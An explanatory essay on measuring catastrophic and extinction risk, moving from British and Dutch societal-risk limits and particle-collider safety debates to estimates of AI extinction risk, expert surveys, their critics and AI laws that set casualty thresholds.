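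A hazard can pass the British test for societal risk but fail the one for individual risk. Suppose a single house stands beside a gas tank, and its only resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying in an explosion. This risk is ten times the upper limit for a member of the public. But the hazard passes the societal test, because accidents with one or more deaths happen once in 1,000 years and the line 0.01/N allows them once in 100 years.

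The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose a million people live around a plant that stores toxic gas. A release would kill 1,000 of them, and the wind would determine which 1,000. Each resident's individual risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year (1 in 2 million), half the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

Over a million people, this risk adds up to 0.5 expected deaths per year. At 1,000 deaths per release, that means one release every 2,000 years on average. The British line permits an accident with 1,000 deaths only once in 100,000 years, so the plant exceeds it by a factor of 50. The plant also fails the 2001 rule without the extended line, because that rule permits an accident with more than 50 deaths only once in 5,000 years, and the plant exceeds this by a factor of 2.5.

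A planner who looked only at individual risk would see no reason to stop building. As long as the risk of a dangerous dose was also below 1 in a million, HSE would not advise against new homes anywhere in the city. And since the societal risk is high only because so many people could die at once, inspectors who followed the enforcement policy in HSE's withdrawn guide would have let the company decide whether to reduce it.

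## Why extinction does not fit on the diagram

*Extinction-level risk* is the probability of an event that kills every living person. On an F–N diagram, this event would lie at the far right, where N is the world population of about 8.2 billion. The formulas for the British and Dutch limit lines still give values at this N. The British line, 0.01/N, permits extinction at a frequency of about 10⁻¹² per year, or once in 820 billion years. The Dutch guideline, 0.001/N², permits it at about 10⁻²³ per year. The two limits differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and by a factor of 82 billion at extinction.

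Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made a similar calculation from British limits on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board did not accept a risk above 1 in a million per year of an event that kills about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths per year. For an event that would kill all six billion people then alive, the frequency would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year to keep expected deaths that low. Kent added that the limit should be about 10⁻²² per year if the people who would have lived later also count.

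The British and Dutch rules were never meant for extinction. The British line is based on accidents that kill 50 or more people at one industrial area, and extinction would kill 160 million times that number. HSE says it has proposed numerical criteria "only for very limited categories of risk". The Dutch guideline began with filling stations, and one argument for its steep slope is the strain on emergency services and survivors. That argument does not apply to extinction, which would leave no emergency services or survivors.

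### Why nobody could show compliance

If an event has not happened in a given number of years, we can be 95% confident that its yearly frequency is below three divided by that number. Humanity would have to survive for about 2.5 trillion years to show in this way that the risk of extinction meets the British line. Our species has existed for some 300,000 years, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 per year, about 8 million times higher than the line allows. Even this bound is doubtful, because only a species that has survived can examine its own record, so people would find no past extinction whether the risk had been high or low.

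The alternative is to argue from theory that a disaster is practically impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of 10⁻¹² per year. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument contains a mistake, and if it does, the risk is 1 in a million per year. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁹ per year, a thousand times her figure. Better calculations of the disaster itself would barely change this total, because nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

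*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The danger is negligible if that number is right, but nobody can be anywhere near that sure that the physical theory behind it is correct.

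Kent's main example is an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the US. Some people feared that it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, so physicists looked for signs that such particles had destroyed other bodies in space. Dar and his colleagues concluded from the observed rate of exploding stars that the collider had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth during its ten years of operation. Kent multiplied this by the world's population of six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

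Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But engineers do the same multiplication for every chemical plant, and anyone who objects to it here must explain why the largest events should be exempt. A better reply to Kent is that the 120 deaths are an upper bound, not an estimate, because the true risk is zero if the accepted theories are right.

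It is also easy to misread an upper bound on risk as showing more safety than it does. Dar's group wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But over that time the upper bound adds up to about 1, so the evidence did not rule out that the collider would destroy the Earth.

Spread over ten years, the group's bound is about 1,600 times the extended British line and more than 100 trillion times the Dutch one. Kent considered the objection that limits this strict would halt much of human activity. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have considerably reduced the bound for the collider. That may be true, but it is hard to imagine research reducing the bound by a factor of 100 trillion.

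### Compton's three in a million

According to a well-known story, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit for a risk of this kind. In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which could start a reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

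The novelist Pearl Buck described the episode in a 1959 article, written after she talked to Compton and quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the project continued.

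There are good reasons to doubt this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, quickly found that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski and his colleagues then showed in detail that hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than the fusion reactions could supply it. In 1976, Bethe wrote: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent finds no basis for deriving a probability in the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues.

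Bethe explained the figure differently over the years. In the same 1976 article, he said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still haunted by the idea. In 2000, he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look reckless with the future of humanity. The figure has also changed in retelling, and Horgan's note gives it as one in three million.

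Compton may have sincerely regarded three in a million as the highest risk he would accept. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, which he would have weighed against a Nazi victory. But he could not have used this limit to decide, because the physicists' calculation did not produce a probability to compare with it. The remaining doubt was whether their argument was complete. Konopinski's group conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work.

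### How much of the expected toll lies in the tail

The far end of an F–N curve can contain most of the expected deaths, even though nobody can measure it. There are almost ten tenfold steps between one death and 8.2 billion, the world population, with three below 1,000 deaths and nearly seven above. On a curve of slope −1, each step contributes equally, so events that kill more than 1,000 people account for a little over two-thirds of the expected deaths. A hazard whose curve follows the British line up to 1,000 deaths and ends there has 0.075 expected deaths per year. If the curve continues to the whole world population, it has 0.234.

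The next table shows how the shares change with the slope if the curve is straight from one death to 8.2 billion and then stops.

| Slope of the curve | Share of expected deaths in events that kill more than 1,000 | Share in events that kill more than 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1% | about 1 in a billion |
| −1.4 | 6% | 0.01% |
| −1 | 70% | 9% |
| −0.41 | over 99.9% | 71% |

An analyst who stops a curve at 1,000 deaths leaves out almost none of the expected deaths if the slope is −2, but almost all of them if it is −0.41. With the shallower slope, she also can't rely on the average death toll in the record because, as with hazard B in the town of 10,000, a typical century contains none of the events that account for most of the expected deaths.

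### From recorded disasters to extinction

Nobody has observed human extinction, so some researchers have fitted a curve to smaller disasters and extended it. They usually assume a *power law*, which is a straight line on an F–N diagram. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) collected published slopes for the number of deaths in different kinds of disaster: −1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, −1.35 for floods, −0.58 for hurricanes, −0.41 for wars and earthquakes, and −0.26 for epidemics of measles and whooping cough. If the line for wars stays straight, most of the expected deaths from wars come from those that kill a large part of humanity. Hanson, an economist, suspects that the collapse of society after such a war would cause many of those deaths, rather than the war itself.

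To get from there to extinction, he had to decide how a disaster's strength translates into deaths when hardly anyone is left. In one version, people hardly differ in their ability to survive, so a disaster strong enough to kill as many people as there are kills them all. For the war curve, this gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 1,000 per year. In the other version, some people are much harder to kill than others, because they live in remote places or have stockpiled food. The number of deaths D then depends on the disaster's strength S and the population T:

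1/D = 1/S + 1/T

In this version of Hanson's model, a disaster whose strength equals the whole population kills half of it. A disaster would have to be about 80 million times stronger to leave fewer than 100 people out of 8.2 billion. Hanson assumed that humanity needs 100 survivors living close together to avoid extinction, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled Polynesia and the New World. The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 500,000 per year. His two results differ by a factor of 500, although both use the same record of wars. He called the analysis "very crude and initial".

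Extending such lines also ignores physical limits. Earthquakes have the same slope as wars, so an extended line would imply that most of the expected deaths from earthquakes come from ones that kill billions of people. But an earthquake shakes only the region around its fault, so its curve has to bend down long before that. Hanson himself notes that the slopes are known only for the range of sizes in the data.

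Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) applied the method to biological weapons in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, they used a slope of −0.5 and assumed one attack per year. The yearly probability of an attack that kills more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. They also assumed that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

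For wars, they used a slope of −0.41 and a rate of one new war every two years, which gives a war with more than five billion deaths about once in 20,000 years. They guessed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of these cases and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the same slope for wars as Hanson, but his simpler version gives a risk of a war killing everyone that is 20 times their risk of a war killing five billion. The height of the line therefore matters as well as its slope. Height is also a problem in the terrorism estimate, which assumes that every attack kills at least one person. The rate of one attack per year is based partly on 42 bioterrorism incidents, and only one of these, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would make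 the result about 40 times lower. However, past attacks are a limited guide to the risk from weapons that could become much easier to build.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this model naive and offer it as a rough first guess, along with two others. Their highest estimate, from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, is more than 10,000 times their lowest, which comes from assessments of laboratory accidents.

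They argue that such uncertainty is not reassuring, and they have a point when the estimate is very small. The true value can be at most 1 in a million below an estimate of 1 in a million, but it can be much further above it. The average over the possible values is therefore likely to exceed the estimate.

The choice of a power law is open to question. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes earlier analyses in which its author fitted 111 types of distribution to the deaths in wars from 1816 to 2014 and in terrorist attacks, and got "astronomically low" probabilities of extinction. A curve can describe the recorded wars well and still be wrong about a war that kills everyone, because no war in the data comes close to that size. These extrapolations assume that the largest disasters follow the same pattern as smaller ones, and the data can't show whether they do.

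### Extinction compared with car crashes

In April 2016, *The Atlantic* reported that a typical person is over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016). *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) gives an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 each year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The report used a yearly human extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, which is about nine times the yearly chance of dying in a crash.

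The figure of 1 in 1,000 came from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed this figure rather than estimating the risk of extinction. Its economists needed a rate at which to discount benefits to later generations. They thought it wrong to value people less because they live later, but accepted a small discount for the possibility that there will be no later generations, which they set at 0.1% per year.

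Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, traces the mistake in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The Global Priorities Project wrote in the text of its report that the Stern Review had "suggested" the figure, but called it an "estimate" in a large-print summary. The journalist based his article on that summary. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the error, the Project published a correction and *The Atlantic* rewrote the article. In a note to readers, the magazine admitted that the article had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate, but it gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", which was ten times too high.

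Hanson's simpler version also gives 1 in 1,000, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support the claim. If the annual risk had been that high since farming began about 10,000 years ago, humanity would have had a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving until now. The figure could still be right for the present, since nuclear weapons are new, but defending it would require strong assumptions about recent dangers.

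Even with a sound estimate, the comparison would have covered only individual risk. In the United States, a 1 in 9,395 annual chance of dying in a crash means about 34,000 deaths a year, in separate crashes. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 means no deaths in almost every year, and then the death of everyone. A ratio of nine may interest a reader who wants to know which is more likely to kill her, but it does not reflect that extinction would kill everyone else too.

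### What changes when nobody survives

A regulator can correct a limit that turns out to be too lenient for chemical plants because people survive the accident and can respond to it. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch rebuilt their dikes and set new standards. After the Buncefield explosion, investigators recommended changes to planning rules. Courts can also award compensation, and engineers can learn from the wreckage. Extinction would leave no one to do any of this or to correct a limit that was too lenient.

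Unlike extinction, a very large disaster that leaves some people alive might still allow humanity to recover. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people and concludes that the remaining 800,000 would probably not die out as a direct result. Hanson thinks even a group of hunter-gatherers could return to today's population and productivity within about 20,000 years.

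The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second takes away humanity's whole future. With today's population, the first war would kill 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill 82 million more. On an F–N diagram with two centimetres for each factor of ten, the points for the two wars would be less than a tenth of a millimetre apart.

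If later generations count as much as people alive now, extinction is a far greater loss. Kent supposed that ten billion people, each living for 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. The loss would then be about 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number of people alive today. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations often greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction, partly because they ignore *background risk*, the chance that humanity dies out later anyway. A constant background risk of 1 in 1,000 per year would leave humanity another 1,000 years on average. With Kent's population and lifespan, the future would then contain about 10¹¹ lives, a million times fewer than in his scenario.

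Another objection is that a large enough number of future lives can justify any precaution against any danger, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this problem Pascal's mugging, its usual name. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary on AI from Homeland Security Newswire, objects that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it becomes tolerable. This is a good reason to demand evidence for the probability of extinction, but it does not show that the loss is smaller than Parfit thought.

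The main alternative to Parfit's view is that harm matters only if it falls on people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who is never born does not miss anything, so it is hard to say who suffers the loss of the future. On this view, a war that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99%. Extinction would still be an immense disaster, but it would be at the far end of the same scale as a train crash. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* uses standard cost–benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend more on preventing events that kill at least five billion people.

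The choice between the two views can determine whether reducing extinction risk looks worth the money. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons by strengthening health systems. Using the risks from their extrapolated curves and including all future generations, they found that saving a year of life would cost $18 to $50. When they discounted future benefits by 1% to 5% a year, so that distant generations hardly counted, the cost rose to between $110,000 and $500,000. Rich countries often regard up to $100,000 per year of life as reasonable in health care, so the programme falls far below that threshold on the first estimate and above it on the second.

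### What people say about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to the public. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order and were then asked which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants got altered versions of the question.

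| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

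Parfit's guess about most people was right. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the victims and did not think of the distant future unless prompted. The answers about zebras and infertility support this, though in the United States the infertility result could have been due to chance. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, and 77% did when told that survival would lead to a utopia.

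The results are weaker evidence about which view people hold on reflection. A reminder about the long-term future may correct an oversight, but it may also suggest to participants what the researchers want to hear. The utopia has no wars, crime or sadness, so the answers show that people would regret losing a perfect future, but few would expect the real future to be perfect. Using 80% instead of Parfit's 99% also makes the test easier for his view. If only deaths count, going from 80% to 100% dead is a quarter as bad as going from none to 80%, whereas going from 99% to 100% is about a hundredth as bad as going from none to 99%.

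In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a question on which the two views of extinction differ. The average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better").

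## AI extinction risk beside traffic deaths

In 2016, *The Atlantic* compared car crashes with extinction from any cause. Writers have since made the same comparison with extinction caused by artificial intelligence. The World Health Organization puts traffic deaths at about 1.2 million a year, which in a world of 8.2 billion people is an average individual risk of about 1.5 in 10,000 per year, or 1 in 6,800. HuffPost Greece, in an article on AI, does the same calculation with rounder numbers and gets 0.01%. It adds that more than 90% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, so most people in rich countries face a lower risk than the average.

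If AI had a 1 in 6,800 chance per year of killing everyone, it would be as dangerous to any one person as traffic. The table compares the two risks. Its last column shows an extinction risk of 10% in ten years, a figure that now comes up often in public debate.

| | Road traffic | AI extinction at the same individual risk | AI extinction at 10% in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 95 |
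| Expected deaths per year | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 86 million |
| Standard deviation of yearly deaths | about 1,100 | about 100 million | about 835 million |
| Chance that a year passes without a death | practically none | 99.985% | 99% |
| Chance that nobody is left after a century | practically none | 1.45% | 65% |

Traffic and the matching AI risk are hazards A and B from the town of 10,000, scaled up to the whole world. Traffic kills more than a million people every year but never kills everyone. AI at the same individual risk would most likely kill nobody this century, but it would have a 1.45% chance of killing everyone. The standard deviation for traffic assumes that road deaths are independent.

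A risk of 10% in ten years is about 1% per year, some 70 times the road figure. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, fewer than the 86 million in the last column. Someone who believes the 10% estimate should therefore think that AI threatens the average person's life more than all diseases and accidents together. The 65% figure for a century assumes that the risk stays constant, but people who give a figure for one decade do not claim that it does.

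Individual risk doesn't always make a catastrophe look small. The British upper limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, and a hazard at 1 in 95 exceeds it by a factor of about 100, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would still reject it. But she would be misled by a much smaller extinction risk. At 1 in a million per year, AI would be at the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable and less than a hundredth as dangerous to each person as traffic, yet it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of killing everyone.

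### Where the 10% comes from

The 10% figure became famous in September 2026. After a colleague resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. Many articles covered the exchange, including the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and some others changed the deadline. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then described his claim as a 10% chance "by 2030". A 10% chance over about four years would be 2.6% per year, or 180 times the road figure instead of 70.

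Such estimates are called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Shendruk's list includes 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. HuffPost Greece reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance of an AI apocalypse by 2030 at zero.

A probability without a deadline can't be compared with a yearly risk on the road. Some estimates do have one, so they can be spread evenly over the years they cover:

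| Who gave the estimate | Chance of extinction | Average per year | Compared with road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% within ten years | over 1% | over 70 times |
| Experts on existential risk, 2022 (median) | 4.75% by 2100 | 0.06% | 4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | one third |
| A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum | 1 in 10 million within ten years | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 15,000 |

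The two 2022 medians come from a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the figure for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The commenter, replying to the post *ai might kill everyone*, was estimating the risk of extinction from any cause. He started from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decade. He then lowered this a hundredfold because humans are resilient and live worldwide. But mammals that died out long ago never built a new technology, so their record is weak evidence about a danger that people create. He was open to a much higher figure if, for example, AI killed a million people in a year.

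Hubinger's yearly figure for AI extinction risk is a million times the commenter's. Estimates of road deaths don't differ nearly that much, and people disagree about how many deaths went unrecorded.

### What the surveys asked

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline given. This would include a world in which machines hold all the power but everyone survives. Even if the time period were known, dividing the answers by the number of years would therefore not give a person's annual risk of death.

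Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the latest round of the survey, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Answers varied widely, with the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

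The same survey shows how much answers can depend on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked the very similar question of when every occupation could be automated, their date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the extinction question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, who had chosen to attend and so were not a random sample. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023.

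Agreement between many answers does not always add evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question. The result matches the researchers' median, but Kauk cautions that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published expert polls. If so, the 241 answers are correlated, as deaths in a flood are, and a mistake in the polls would affect them all.

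### The objection that there is no method

Researchers can estimate the probability of dying on the road from more than a million deaths a year. They have no such record for human extinction caused by AI, and never could, because no one would survive to compile it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished in 2026, bases its argument on this difference. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past observations, theory or personal judgement. Car insurers use past observations. They estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, known as a *reference class*, and choosing different data might change the result by 20%. For an asteroid impact, forecasters can use physics to fill much of the gap in the record.

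Narayanan and Kapoor find neither kind of support for estimates of AI extinction risk. Forecasters have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely people are to build an AI far more capable than themselves, or to lose control of it. Forecasters are left with judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is too weak a basis for public policy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, burdens companies and users, and it owes them a reason they can examine.

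They do not object to all forecasts. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable. Other critics go further. Shendruk calls the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities, and that most insiders who assign them know little about the fields the disaster would supposedly come from.

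The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that forecasts are guesses shaped partly by what people want. She had already written that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". Even so, she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than forecasters who give higher figures. Judging one estimate better than another is hard to reconcile with the view that the numbers contain almost no information.

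A Homeland Security Newswire commentary warns against letting the severity of an outcome distract from its probability. Severity is little evidence of likelihood, and the commentary recommends that analysts assess demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. In the table at the start of this section, for example, nearly all the uncertainty in "86 million expected deaths per year" comes from the 1% risk estimate, because the world's population is known to within a few percent. If the true risk is a thousand times lower, so are the expected deaths, but readers cannot tell that from the 86 million figure.

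Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, tries to apply the standard parts of a risk calculation and finds each of them vague:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of the hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable that is. The exposure might be everyone alive, or all later generations as well. The hazard is harder to name. In one common story, AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone, so the direct hazard is the virus. Benthall concludes that people who fear this should worry at least as much about weak public health institutions. He also suspects that if such a virus is possible, somebody would eventually make it without AI. That reply is incomplete, because a tool that makes a dangerous act easier can make it more frequent as well as earlier, and a risk estimate measures frequency.

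In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball treats the numbers as secondary. He objects that the industry sets the terms of debate and that the public assumes the people who build the technology must know best.

### Replies to the critics

If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to support one of 1 in 10 million, so the lack of a method is no reason to think the risk is small. Someone who gives Hubinger's figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, would arrive at an overall estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is still around 70% of the figure for road deaths. To regard AI as much less dangerous than traffic, she would have to be considerably more than 99% sure that Hubinger's figure is wrong.

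A critic could object that the same reasoning gives weight to anyone who predicts catastrophe with a high enough probability. Whether Hubinger's estimate deserves even a 1% weight depends on his reasons, so resolving the dispute requires evaluating the arguments about AI itself.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He compares the debate to a series of layers: the objections that first come to mind, the usual answers to them, the answers to those answers, and so on. Until recently, he writes, his reasons for dismissing the danger came from the first layer. He does not try to persuade readers of any particular probability.

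His one calculation is that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth, the result would be about 820,000 lives. Eight million is the number of people killed on the world's roads in nearly seven years.

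Critics of p(doom) can accept the multiplication and still ask how anyone would know that the probability had fallen by that much. A road engineer can count crashes before and after installing a guard rail, but there is no such count for the institute's work, so Gowers's conclusion depends mostly on his assumption that the work lowers the probability by that amount. His calculation does show that an effort can be worthwhile even if its chance of mattering is small, whether the starting probability is 2% or 20%.

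A reader who replied to Hanania argued similarly that extinction risks of 2% and 17% warrant much the same policy of reducing them by a few orders of magnitude. Another noted that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will restrict the technology. Citing their forecasts as a reason not to restrict it would be a mistake. Road statistics need similar care because they count the deaths that remain with seat belts and speed limits in place.

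Researchers can also favour caution without agreeing on a probability of extinction. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks whether exchanging estimates of AI extinction risk is a good way to start conversations about regulation or to avoid them. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Both statements can be true, because a figure may be reasonable as one person's degree of belief and still fall far short of what a regulator would accept in a safety report.

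### Counting each life once

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis offers a way to act on these estimates without assuming scale aversion or taking a view about future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley used it to argue for more US government spending against catastrophes.

Gowers's reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in extinction risk, applied to the roughly 340 million people in the United States, would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, as many as American road crashes cause in ten years. At the $8 million per death the Environmental Protection Agency used, the benefit is about $2.7 trillion. A programme that achieved this reduction for a tenth of that sum would easily pass the test the agency applies to air pollution.

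The result counts each victim as a road safety analyst would and gives no extra weight to everyone dying at once, so it does not depend on scale aversion. But it leaves out the 96% of victims who live in other countries, as well as the loss of humanity's future. It also does not show how strong the evidence is. A dollar spent on a dangerous junction and a dollar spent on AI safety can have the same expected benefit, but only the junction's benefit can be checked against a count of deaths.

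The method works less well when the risk is large. A value of $8 million per death means that a person would pay about $800 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At the same rate, a person would pay $80,000 every year to avoid a 1% annual chance of dying, which is more than most Americans earn. The value comes from decisions about small risks, and people can't keep paying at that rate as the risk grows.

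The same accounting can also favour taking the risk. Suppose advanced AI led to medicines that prevented half of the 60 million deaths a year. A 20-year delay would result in 600 million more deaths, as many as the expected deaths from a 7% chance of extinction. Someone who counted only the deaths of people alive today might prefer to go ahead at any risk below that.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would change this argument's answer, because medicine postpones death, whereas extinction takes all of a child's remaining life. The argument also assumes that the delay would not make AI any safer. The benefit and the danger may also be linked. One of Hanania's readers argued that an AI able to cure all diseases would be much more capable of killing everyone too, so the chance of the cures and the chance of disaster can't be treated as unrelated.

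Death counts also don't show who decides to take the risk. Véliz compares AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis, who gambled mostly with other people's money. Limits on individual risk exist to protect people from bearing the danger of something that benefits someone else.

### Casualty thresholds without a frequency

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of a single incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also defines catastrophe by the casualties in one incident. These casualty thresholds correspond to N in the F–N diagram, but neither law sets a limit for F, how often such an incident may happen.

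HSE's rule for major hazards also uses a figure of 50 deaths, but it limits the frequency to 1 in 5,000 per year. An inspector can therefore compare a plant's estimated risk with the rule. A law that specifies only a number of deaths requires a company to describe how it handles the danger, but sets no limit on the estimated frequency.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use *capability thresholds*. When tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards before it goes further. The advantage is that a company can run such tests today, whereas it can't observe a rate of catastrophes. To estimate that rate from a capability, it would also need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would get past the safeguards, and how many victims an attack would have.

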